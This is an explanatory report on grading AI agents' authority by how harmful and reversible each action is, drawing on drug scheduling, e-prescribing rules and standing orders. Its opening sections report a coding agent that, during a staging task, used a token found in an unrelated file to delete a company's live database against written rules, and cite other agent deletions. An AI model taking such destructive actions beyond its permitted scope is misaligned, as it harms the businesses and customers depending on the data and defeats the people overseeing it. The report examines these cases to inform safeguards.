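# Grading AI agent authority by how reversible and harmful each action is

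## What does it mean to grade an agent's authority action by action?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it change things outside itself, such as files, accounts or messages. Grading its authority action by action means sorting the things it can do into classes and giving each class its own rule. The agent may go ahead alone, must tell someone, must wait for approval, or may not act at all. An action's class depends on how much harm it does if it turns out to be wrong and how far anyone can undo it. Some agent products already offer a rough version of this in their permission settings. Medicine has much older versions in its rules on who may prescribe which drug and what a nurse may give without asking a doctor.

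### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle records. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), which Jer Crane, the company's founder, posted on X about thirty hours later.

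The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It needed an API token to do this, which works as a password between programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it could also delete production data, the data behind customers' live bookings.

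The deletion took one command and nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation. The volume's backups were stored inside it, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane, who was at his computer, told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he then started getting texts because systems were going down. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

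Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data had been recovered, according to Farrant (2026) in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the company keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard.

Press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken after Crane asked it for an explanation. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards in the same way it writes any other text. But it does match Crane's statement that the project's written rules forbade unrequested destructive commands. Those rules didn't prevent the deletion, because the token allowed it.

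A permission here is whatever a credential, account or setting allows an agent to do. Crane and Railway disagree about how narrow the permission could have been. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds existed, but that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. In both accounts, the permission determined whether the deletion could run but did not show how much PocketOS could lose or whether anyone could recover it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) makes the general point that permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake is recoverable.

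A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. A Railway employee explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. Railway has since made deletions through the programming interface reversible for 48 hours too.

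### Stakes and reversibility

Tools separate an agent from a chatbot. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the files, websites and systems within reach). Without tools, a model can read an expense receipt but cannot file it. Each grade applies to a tool call, which is one request by the agent to run one tool. The PocketOS deletion, for example, was a single tool call.

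Many tool calls change nothing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on the outside world by editing files, sending emails or moving money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use going to tools that act rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures show which tools people installed and only roughly which ones their agents ran. Even so, a rule for tools that act now covers a large part of what agents are equipped to do.

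The stakes of an action are the size of the harm if it turns out to be wrong. Its reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can undo its effects, and how much effort or money that takes. The two are different but easy to confuse, because the frightening examples tend to be both harmful and hard to undo. Four ordinary actions show the difference.

| Action | Stakes | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
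| Renaming a file in a private folder | Low: someone loses a minute looking for it | High: rename it back |
| Ordering £40,000 of stock from a supplier that allows free cancellation until the next day | High: the money may be needed for wages | High until the deadline, poor afterwards |
| Posting the wrong closing time on a shop's public page | Low: a few wasted trips | Low: the shop can delete the post, but people have read it |
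| Emailing a patient's records to the wrong address | High: a serious breach of privacy | Low: the recipient has them |

A check based only on stakes would stop the £40,000 stock order but let the post go out, and one based only on reversibility would do the opposite. The order also shows that being able to undo an action helps only if somebody notices in time. A 48-hour window would have been ample for Crane, who knew within minutes, but it would do little for a company whose agent deletes an archive that nobody opens until the end of the tax year.

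Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action exactly restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The PocketOS deletion evidently met the first condition, thanks to Railway. It failed the second because neither the agent nor Crane could recover the last three months of data without Railway's help. It failed the third by Saturday morning, when the rental firms opened without their bookings. Recovering all the data did not undo the disruption to the firms' weekend, so calling the deletion reversible would accurately describe the database but not the action.

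Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi edited a file, then edited a different paragraph to simulate a colleague's work, and then restored the saved original. The restoration erased the colleague's edit in every trial. A merge that compared the three versions removed the first edit and kept the second, but when both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. These were small tests on synthetic files, but the same problem arises when someone restores Friday's database on Monday and has to decide what to do with the bookings customers entered over the weekend.

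Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on its circumstances, and the name of a tool is a poor guide to it. In a test by the same authors, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Deletions by agents also vary in how reversible they are. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that a coding agent had removed 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. In October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work with it. PocketOS had a similar deletion, but its hosting company recovered the data.

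### Grading actions and grading systems

Most existing schemes grade something larger than a single action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives a whole system one risk tier. Its worked example, a typical tool-using agent, scores highest on how many systems it reaches and how many ways data can leave, and is rated Tier 3, "High Risk". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's independence by the user's role. Its five levels run from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who watches it.

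How independently an agent acts is separate from how much it can reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "autonomy" for how far an agent acts without human intervention and "action space" for everything it can get at through its tools and permissions. An agent may ask before every step and still have access to a bank account, or never ask when all it can do is search a library catalogue.

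A single grade for a whole system works poorly because one agent does very different things within one task. James Cook, a senior partner at IBM whom Aquino interviewed, gives the example of an employee who asks a personnel agent about parental leave. The agent might explain the policy, work out the employee's eligibility, suggest a plan and then file the request. One rule for the whole system would either slow down the explanation needlessly or let the agent file the request without anyone seeing it. At PocketOS the agent was working in staging, where a loose rule is reasonable for nearly everything it had to do, except for a call that reached outside staging.

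Grading an agent's authority action by action means setting rules for individual actions, because they differ in how reversible and harmful they are. In the simplest form, users set these rules by hand. Anthropic explains that people using its apps can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so that the model reads a calendar freely but asks before it sends anyone an invitation. Finer schemes also consider the details of each tool call. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a scale for how severe the outcome of an attack on an agent is, grades the tools of an office workspace by reversibility and by who is affected. Reading and searching are at level 0, and sharing a file is at level 5. Creating a calendar event is at level 2, but the same tool call moves to level 4 if the guest list includes an outsider.

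Some calls are hard to grade even this way. A command to run a script is only as safe as the script, so Cursor built a reviewing model that can open the file before it decides. Graders also disagree about the same action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* counts adding text to a file as irreversible, while Waghmare and Sufi treat it as restorable if the system saved a private copy beforehand. Both are defensible because they assume different backups, but an organisation has to know which assumption its grades depend on. A four-tier scheme that combines stakes with reversibility is one way to write such assumptions down.

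System-level grades are still useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent at all and which credentials to leave within its reach. Keeping powerful tokens off the machine would have protected PocketOS without any grading of actions. But system-level grades are too coarse to determine what should happen when an agent makes a particular call.

### How often agents do things they cannot undo

Grading an agent's calls would achieve little if a large share of them were irreversible, because a person would have to review nearly everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement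 for human approval, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These labels are Claude's judgments, based on reading each call with its surrounding context. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where they could check Claude against internal data, it was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures for human involvement as an upper bound. The labels also do not separate real actions from tests. All the calls came from one company's models, and nearly half came from software engineering, where saved versions make much of the work easy to reverse.

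Claude also judged each call in isolation, because Anthropic had no reliable way to join calls from its public interface into sessions. The 0.8% figure is therefore of limited use for judging whole tasks. If irreversible calls fell at random, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. They surely cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the true figure lower, but the study's data aren't enough to calculate it. Labeling calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over a series of individually harmless steps.

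Taken at face value, 0.8% is one call in 125, which a person could plausibly review, but in practice a cautious rule stops far more. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack, their checker would have paused for approval at 1,904 of 8,761 calls, more than one in five. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different kinds of work and the checker also stops actions that someone could undo with some effort or expense. Still, the gap suggests that the hard part is telling dangerous calls from the many that only might be dangerous, and each unnecessary pause takes up someone's attention. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends human involvement where wrong decisions can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare and policing, but says it is often impractical,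 partly because people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

AI agents raise a question that hospitals and clinics had to settle long before agents existed: which acts need a fresh decision by an accountable person each time, and which can that person authorise in advance? A doctor cannot personally decide on every vaccination, but nobody wants strong opioids handed out on the same terms as vaccines.

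## How do controlled-substance schedules limit what a prescriber may do?

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs that people might abuse into five classes called schedules, numbered I to V. A drug's schedule determines whether a doctor can prescribe it, what form the prescription must take and how often a pharmacist can refill it. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces these rules.

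### What puts a drug in a schedule

The U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024) lists the findings officials must make before placing a drug in a schedule. The examples below come from the DEA's *Pharmacist's Manual* (2022).

- Schedule I: a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and a lack of accepted safety even under medical supervision. Heroin is an example.
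- Schedule II: a high potential for abuse, an accepted medical use (perhaps with severe restrictions), and a risk that abuse leads to severe psychological or physical dependence. Oxycodone is an example.
- Schedule III: less potential for abuse than drugs in Schedules I and II, an accepted medical use, and a risk of moderate or low physical dependence or high psychological dependence. Ketamine is an example.
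- Schedule IV: a low potential for abuse relative to Schedule III, an accepted medical use, and a risk of limited dependence relative to Schedule III. Diazepam (Valium) is an example.
- Schedule V: the same findings as Schedule IV, but relative to Schedule IV. Cough syrups with a little codeine are an example.

The findings that define each schedule contain no numbers, and Schedules IV and V are defined almost entirely by comparison with the schedule above, so placing a drug takes judgement. The top two schedules differ mainly in whether American medicine has a use for the drug, so the order is not a simple scale of danger. Fentanyl is much stronger than heroin, but it is in Schedule II rather than Schedule I because doctors use it.

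The same drug can be in several schedules. Codeine alone is in Schedule II. A tablet with up to 90 milligrams of codeine and another active ingredient, such as Tylenol with codeine, is in Schedule III, and a cough syrup with no more than 200 milligrams per 100 millilitres is in Schedule V. A pharmacist therefore has to know the amount of codeine and what it is mixed with to determine which rules apply.

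### What changes with the schedule

The table gives the main federal rules from the DEA's manual. States can add stricter ones.

| | Schedule I | Schedule II | Schedules III and IV | Schedule V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a doctor prescribe it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Form of an ordinary prescription | None | Signed on paper or electronically | Paper, fax, electronic or by phone | Paper, fax, electronic or by phone |
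| Phone order in an emergency | No | Yes, with a signed prescription within seven days | Phone orders are always allowed | Phone orders are always allowed |
| Refills | None | None | Up to five within six months | As many as the prescriber authorises |
| DEA registration | Researchers need it | Prescriber and pharmacy need it | Prescriber and pharmacy need it | Prescriber and pharmacy need it |

Among the drugs that doctors can prescribe, the rules change most between Schedules II and III. As the DEA restated in the Federal Register (2023), a Schedule II drug needs a written prescription except in limited emergencies, while a phone call is enough for the schedules below. Schedules III and IV have the same prescribing rules even though the findings required to place a drug in each one differ, so the five schedules have only about four sets of rules.

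Schedule II prescriptions cannot be refilled, but a doctor can write several at once, covering up to 90 days in total, and mark each later one with the earliest date a pharmacy may fill it. The doctor must first conclude that this creates no undue risk of abuse or diversion (the drug reaching someone other than the patient). The patient then doesn't have to see the doctor every month.

The emergency rule is a narrow exception that lets treatment start before the paperwork is complete, but makes the pharmacist responsible for checking that the paperwork arrives. The doctor must judge that the patient needs the drug immediately, that no suitable alternative exists and that a written prescription is not reasonably possible. The doctor must phone in the order personally, and the pharmacist can supply only enough for the emergency. If the pharmacist does not know the caller, they must make a reasonable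 effort to confirm that the order came from a registered prescriber, for example by calling back on a listed number. If no signed prescription follows within seven days, the pharmacist must report the doctor to the DEA. A pharmacist who does not report loses the legal authority for having supplied the drug.

Authority also depends on who is prescribing. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can register only for the schedules that their state allows them to prescribe. A pharmacist can sell certain controlled products without a prescription if no federal or state law requires one. The buyer must be at least 18, and the pharmacist must record the sale and can sell only a limited amount to one person in 48 hours.

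### A Schedule II prescription from signature to pharmacy

A surgeon who wants to send a patient home with oxycodone can sign a paper prescription, because the DEA's own rules make electronic prescribing optional, according to its *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A*. But the requirements for electronic prescriptions show more clearly how the law ties a decision to one person. They are in *Electronic Prescriptions* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

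Before signing anything, the surgeon has to prove who they are. A federally approved company checks the surgeon's identity and issues a signing credential through two channels, such as email and a phone call. A hospital can instead check its own doctors by comparing each doctor with their photo identification and confirming that their state licence and any DEA registration they need are current.

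To sign, the surgeon needs both the credential and permission in the prescribing software, which takes two people to grant. In a private practice, at least one of them must be a registered prescriber. In a hospital, the office that approves the list of prescribers must be separate from the one that enters their permissions, so that no administrator can add a prescriber alone.

A nurse or clerk can then enter the oxycodone prescription. The surgeon must review the patient's name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity and the directions, and mark the prescription as ready. If anyone changes these details afterwards, the surgeon must review them again. While the details are on the screen, the software displays a statement that completing the next step legally signs the prescription. The eCFR's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription* gives the wording, which includes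 a warning that only the named practitioner may complete that step.

That next step requires two of three things: something the surgeon knows, such as a password; something the surgeon has, such as a device separate from the computer; or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. A fingerprint reader or similar system must not wrongly accept a stranger more than once in a thousand attempts. The DEA requires two factors because other people can observe, guess or hack a password and use it without the doctor's knowledge. The token that the agent found at PocketOS had a similar weakness, because it worked for whoever held it.

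The surgeon can sign several prescriptions for one patient together but cannot sign for several patients at once. The software then seals the record with a digital signature. Any later change to the required details cancels the prescription, and the software must not send an unsigned prescription. So the surgeon's approval covers only this drug, in this amount, for this patient.

These controls include safeguards for when credentials are lost or misused. A surgeon who loses the signing device must report it within one business day of noticing the loss. The software also sends each prescriber a monthly log of their controlled-drug prescriptions, so the surgeon can spot any they never signed.

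When the prescription arrives, the pharmacy's software checks that the surgeon signed it. The pharmacist must then judge whether it is valid. Under the eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a controlled-drug prescription is valid only if a practitioner issued it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber has the main responsibility for this, but the pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility" and cannot lawfully fill an improper prescription even if the signature is genuine.

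A pharmacist must refuse a prescription that they know is improper, and is not legally required to fill a doubtful one. According to the DEA, prosecutors can charge a pharmacist who deliberately ignores a high probability that a prescription has no legitimate purpose. The offence is a felony that can lead to prison, and the pharmacy can lose its registration.

This makes the pharmacist a second decision-maker who does not work for the surgeon and is accountable for their own decision. But the pharmacist usually knows much less about the patient, and the threat of prosecution gives them a reason to turn away some people who need the drug. A good pharmacist will often notice a wrong dose, though the rules specific to scheduled drugs mainly concern who signed the prescription and for what purpose.

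### Dangerous drugs that have no schedule

Insulin can kill a patient within hours if a nurse gives ten times the intended dose. Concentrated potassium chloride, which hospitals dilute to treat low potassium, can stop the heart within minutes if someone injects it undiluted. Neither drug is a controlled substance, because hardly anyone takes either one for pleasure or becomes addicted to it.

Schedules were never meant to address these dangers. The U.S. Code lists eight factors for officials to consider when they schedule a drug, and most concern abuse, dependence or the state of the science. One is the broad factor of risk to public health, but none mentions how easily a nurse could confuse two vials or whether an antidote exists. A drug can even be more tightly controlled than one whose harm is harder to reverse. Fentanyl is in Schedule II, and naloxone can reverse an overdose of it if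 someone gives it in time. Concentrated potassium chloride is unscheduled, even though an injection of it leaves far less time for treatment.

Hospitals use high-alert lists to identify drugs that carry a heightened risk of serious harm when used in error. The best known is the *List of High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit. Mistakes with these drugs are not necessarily more common than with others, but they are more harmful. The list includes insulin, concentrated potassium chloride, drugs that prevent blood clots, chemotherapy and opioids, so morphine is both a Schedule II drug and a high-alert one. In this report's terms, a high-alert list grades the stakes of a mistake, which schedules do not.

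Each hospital chooses its own safeguards for drugs on the list, such as standard doses, warning labels, limits on where the drug is kept, and independent double checks. Listing a drug does not trigger a fixed legal rule. Potassium chloride shows why storage matters. In 1998 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published an alert on ten deaths from potassium chloride. Eight of the patients had received the concentrated form directly, and in six of those cases staff had mistaken it for another drug, mostly because the packaging looked similar. The commission recommended taking the concentrate off the wards, which keeps nurses there from picking it up by mistake even when they are tired or rushed.

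An independent double check is a weaker safeguard because it depends on people. Two nurses separately work out the dose and compare the drug with the order before sharing their answers. In what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse instead says "this is four units, can you confirm?", and the second is likely to see four units.

A small simulation suggests that a second person can help catch medication errors. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass et al., 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking and planted two mistakes. Double checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, and of a wrong weight-based dose from 9% to 33%. The improvement for the dose could be due to chance, and nurses who double-checked still missed the wrong dose about two-thirds of the time.

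The evidence from real wards is less encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. Of those three, one found fewer errors with double checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff complied. None of the 13 measured whether double checking reduced harm to patients. The review found insufficient evidence that double checking was better than single checking.

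A later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), helps explain why. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 doses, but only 36 of them (1%) got an independent check. Nearly all the rest got a primed check. Where double-checking was required, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors. Where it was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors, perhaps because those nurses were more careful or because they saved the check for cases that worried them.

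The ward studies provide little evidence about independent checks, because nurses so rarely carried them out. They do show that when a hospital requires thousands of second opinions, the second person usually confirms the first person's answer. I would trust removing potassium concentrate from the ward much more than requiring a second signature on the chart.

### What happened when hydrocodone moved up a schedule

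Hydrocodone is an opioid painkiller that Americans mostly take in combination with paracetamol, under brand names such as Vicodin. Congress originally put these combinations in Schedule III, and on 6 October 2014 the DEA moved them to Schedule II. Doctors could then no longer authorise refills or phone in a routine prescription. Because the drug itself did not change, the move is one of the best opportunities to see what a stricter schedule does.

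*Effect of US Drug Enforcement Administration's Rescheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Analgesic Products on Opioid Analgesic Prescribing* (Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton, 2016) compared national pharmacy data for the year before and the year after rescheduling. Prescriptions for hydrocodone combinations fell by 22% and the number of tablets by 16%. Nearly three quarters of the fall in prescriptions came from the loss of refills. Prescriptions for other opioids rose by about 5% and the number of tablets by about 1%.

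Since the number of prescriptions fell more than the number of tablets, the average prescription grew by about 8%. This could be because small refills disappeared, but a study of surgery patients in Michigan suggests that doctors also changed how they prescribed. Habbouche and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change With Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery*, analysed records of about 22,000 patients. After hydrocodone moved to the stricter schedule, refills fell, but the first prescription grew by the equivalent of about seven hydrocodone tablets. The total amount of opioids patients obtained in the 30 days after surgery did not change significantly. Surgeons seem to have prescribed more at the start because they could no longer add more later with a phone call.

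Several studies of cancer patients examined which drugs replaced hydrocodone. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices* compared older patients with early-stage breast cancer before and after the change, adjusting for differences between the two groups. The share using hydrocodone fell from about 55% to nearly 40%, while the share using other opioids rose from around 43% to 50%. Use of tramadol, a weaker opioid now in Schedule IV, rose the most.

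Comparing use before and after a rule can make the rule appear to have caused a change that was already under way. *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* also examined the trend, and found that hydrocodone use was falling before the drug was rescheduled. Use dropped sharply when the drug was rescheduled, then kept falling at about the old rate. Use of other opioids rose briefly and then tapered off, which suggests that some of the substitution was temporary. The study found no significant link between rescheduling and long-term hydrocodone use. Among white patients who qualified for both Medicare and Medicaid, for example, the adjusted odds of long-term use after rescheduling were 0.81 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.14), which is consistent with either a sizeable fall or a small rise.

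*Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management* found no significant immediate change in hydrocodone use or dose among people dying of lung cancer after the drug was rescheduled, only a steady decline throughout the period. The paper suggests that national efforts to reduce opioid prescribing contributed to the decline, especially the 2016 guideline from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That guideline explicitly excluded end-of-life care, but doctors may have become more cautious there too.

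A literature review cited in *Opioid deprescribing* also found less hydrocodone and more of other opioids, particularly codeine and to a lesser extent tramadol. The DEA had put tramadol in Schedule IV only weeks before it rescheduled hydrocodone, which may have limited the increase in tramadol. The review could not establish how the substitution happened.

The rescheduling clearly reduced hydrocodone prescribing, and nationally, prescriptions for other opioids rose by less than hydrocodone prescriptions fell. It is much harder to say whether patients were better off, because prescription counts do not distinguish patients who stopped taking a drug they did not need from those who went without pain relief. A patient who turned to an illegal supplier would also look like a success in these counts.

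### Do legal classes match measured harm?

All this assumes that officials put drugs in roughly the right classes. The best-known challenge comes from Britain, where the law places illegal drugs in Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. David Nutt, a psychiatrist who advised the British government on drugs until the Home Secretary dismissed him in 2009, tried to measure the drugs' harm directly and compare it with their classes.

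In *Development of a rational scale to assess the harm of drugs of potential misuse* (2007), Nutt, King and colleagues asked experts to score 20 substances from 0 to 3 on nine kinds of harm (three physical, three related to dependence and three social), then averaged the scores. Heroin and cocaine scored highest. Alcohol and tobacco, both legal, ranked fifth and ninth, above the Class A drugs LSD (fourteenth) and ecstasy (eighteenth). The researchers found no significant correlation between a drug's score and its class.

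A simple average treats every kind of harm as equally important, which is hard to defend. For *Drug harms in the UK* (2010), Nutt, King and Phillips used a more careful method called multicriteria decision analysis. A panel scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine for harm to the user and seven for harm to other people. On each criterion the most harmful drug got 100, and a drug that was half as harmful got 50. The panel then gave each criterion a weight by judging how much the gap between the least and most harmful drug mattered compared with the gap on other criteria. A drug's total was the sum of its scores multiplied by the weights:

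total harm = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 16 × score 16)

The weights add up to 1, so the total also runs from 0 to 100. Alcohol scored 72, heroin 55, crack cocaine 54, ecstasy 9 and LSD 7. The totals had almost no correlation with the legal classes (0.04).

Alcohol ranks first largely because of the harm it does to others, which contributed 46 of its 72 points. For harm to users alone, crack cocaine led with 37, followed by heroin with 34 and methamphetamine with 32, and alcohol dropped to fourth. Both rankings are valid, but one measures total harm and the other only harm to users, a distinction that a single total hides.

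Critics questioned the rankings themselves as well as the weights. Rolles and Measham (2011), in *Questioning the method and utility of ranking drug harms in drug policy*, argued that such rankings mix up the harm a drug does with the harm its legal status causes. For instance, some of the harm to heroin users comes from dirty needles and unknown doses, which are partly results of prohibition. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, doubted that any single ranking could tell a government how to schedule a drug. A ban might greatly reduce the use of one harmful drug but have little effect on the use of another, and a harm score would not show the difference.

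Fischer and Kendall (2011) replied in the same journal that the scales could be improved, but that policy based on limited science was better than policy based on none. The scores have also proved fairly repeatable. In *European rating of drug harms* (2015), van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues had 40 experts from across the European Union score the same 20 drugs, and the results closely matched the British ones. Agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right, however, and two of the researchers had also worked on the 2010 study.

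I think the critics are right that a harm score cannot choose a rule on its own. But a correlation of 0.04 is a serious problem for the claim that the British classes reflect harm. It is less direct evidence against the prescribing rules, because Classes A to C mainly set criminal penalties. Britain has separate schedules for medical use, which can treat a drug differently. Heroin is in Class A, but doctors can prescribe it for severe pain under its medical name, diamorphine.

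## How do standing orders let staff act without asking a doctor each time?

Unlike a Schedule II prescription, which covers one patient, a standing order covers every patient who meets its criteria. A doctor decides once, in writing, what staff should do for those patients, and a nurse can then act without a new order each time. The order gives the nurse no authority to act for patients who don't meet the criteria, so the nurse must ask a clinician about them.

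Flu vaccination is the most familiar use of standing orders. A typical order covers adults who have not yet had this season's vaccine. It excludes anyone who had a severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose, and it lists moderate or severe illness on the day as a reason to wait or ask a doctor. It also gives the dose, the injection site, the details to record and the steps to take if the patient reacts badly. The medical director signs the order and sets its expiry date. A computer could confirm the patient's age, earlier doses and known allergies if they were all on record. But somebody has to look at the patient to judge how ill they are, and ask about any reaction that was never recorded.

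### Four kinds of advance authority

Standing orders are one of four common arrangements. The table's last column is a simplification, because liability depends on the facts of a case and, in the United States, on state law.

| | Who authorises it | Who acts | Which patients | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | A doctor, often a medical director | Nurses, paramedics and other permitted staff | Anyone who meets the written criteria | The signer for the criteria, the staff member for applying them |
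| Nurse or therapist protocol | The doctors in charge of a unit or clinic | Nurses or respiratory therapists | Patients already under a doctor's care | The treating doctor for overall care, the nurse or therapist for each step |
| Collaborative practice agreement (US) | A doctor or other prescriber, by agreement with a pharmacist | The pharmacist | Patients whom the prescriber has diagnosed and referred, or a wider group in some states | The prescriber for the diagnosis, the pharmacist for decisions about the drugs |
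| Patient group direction (UK) | A doctor or dentist and a pharmacist sign it, and an organisation such as an NHS trust approves it | Registered professionals whom the organisation has named | A defined group, whose members staff usually cannot identify in advance | The organisation for the direction, the professional for deciding that the patient fits it |

Standing orders and protocols overlap. A standing order usually covers one act, such as giving a vaccine, while a protocol covers a series of steps, such as raising a dose every few weeks until a patient's blood pressure reaches a target.

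A collaborative practice agreement gives the person acting more discretion than a standing order does. A doctor might diagnose an irregular heartbeat, prescribe the blood thinner warfarin and refer the patient to a pharmacist. The pharmacist then orders blood tests and changes the dose within the agreement's limits. State law determines which drugs these agreements can cover and whether they can include controlled substances.

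Patient group directions give staff less discretion. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list what each one must contain, including its start and end dates, the patients it excludes, the maximum dose and the circumstances in which staff must seek a doctor's advice. A nurse working under a direction cannot pass the task to an assistant. Directions can cover only a few controlled drugs, such as morphine for the immediate treatment of someone who is sick or injured.

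### The American hospital rule

In February 2008 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance that would have defeated most of the purpose of standing orders by requiring a practitioner to approve the order for each patient before treatment. The guidance alarmed emergency nurses, according to Relias Media's *CMS says yes, ED nurses can use standing orders*. In October CMS clarified that a doctor could sign later and wrote that the timing of the paperwork should not delay an effective response to an emergency.

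The present rule dates from 2012, when CMS announced in the Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012) that medical, nursing and pharmacy staff would have to approve standing orders. The regulation, 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3), is in the eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021). A hospital may use pre-printed or electronic standing orders, order sets and protocols only if it meets four conditions:

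- The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders have reviewed and approved them.
- They are consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.
- The same groups review them regularly to check that they are still useful and safe.
- The practitioner who gave the order, or another who is responsible for the patient, promptly dates, times and signs it in the patient's record.

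CMS explains these conditions to hospital inspectors in *A-0457* (2013). Under the guidance, a document counts as a standing order if it lets a nurse start treatment before a practitioner has ordered it for that patient, whatever the hospital calls the document. A menu from which a doctor picks treatments does not count, because nothing happens until the doctor chooses. But if the menu includes a protocol that lets nurses start replacing a patient's potassium, the hospital has to get that protocol approved as a standing order.

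Each order must list specific criteria for starting it, such as a diagnosis or a clinical situation. Under the guidance, hospitals may not use standing orders in a way that requires nurses to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. So a hospital cannot write "give if appropriate" and leave the nurse to decide when that is.

Staff must add the order to the patient's record when they start it, or as soon as possible afterwards. The responsible doctor can then sign, change or cancel it, or refuse to sign because the patient did not need the treatment. A refusal often comes too late to prevent anything, since the patient may already have had the drug. But the record must show the refusal, which gives the hospital evidence that its criteria were too loose or that somebody misapplied them.

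An annual review is enough to meet the third condition. Reviewers should look for preventable harm, changes in national guidelines and cases where staff departed from the protocol. Inspectors also check whether the order matches practice by asking staff how they would use it and comparing their answers with the document.

How tightly standing orders are controlled depends on the act. Flu and pneumococcal vaccines never need a doctor's signature, but most other treatments given under a standing order need one afterwards. Hospitals may not use standing orders to restrain patients or put them in seclusion. These distinctions have little to do with how complicated the act is. Tying a patient's wrists to a bed is simple, for example, but it takes away their freedom.

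The American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) confirms that the hospital conditions still apply and adds that insurers can impose their own limits. Even when a hospital follows its standing order correctly, Medicare may refuse to pay for a test if the record doesn't show that this particular patient needed it.

### Inside a ventilator protocol

A ventilator is a machine that breathes for a patient. The longer patients stay on one, the greater their risk of lung infections and blood clots, but a patient who comes off too early may need the breathing tube put back. Taking a patient off is called weaning, and hospitals have tested weaning protocols in many trials.

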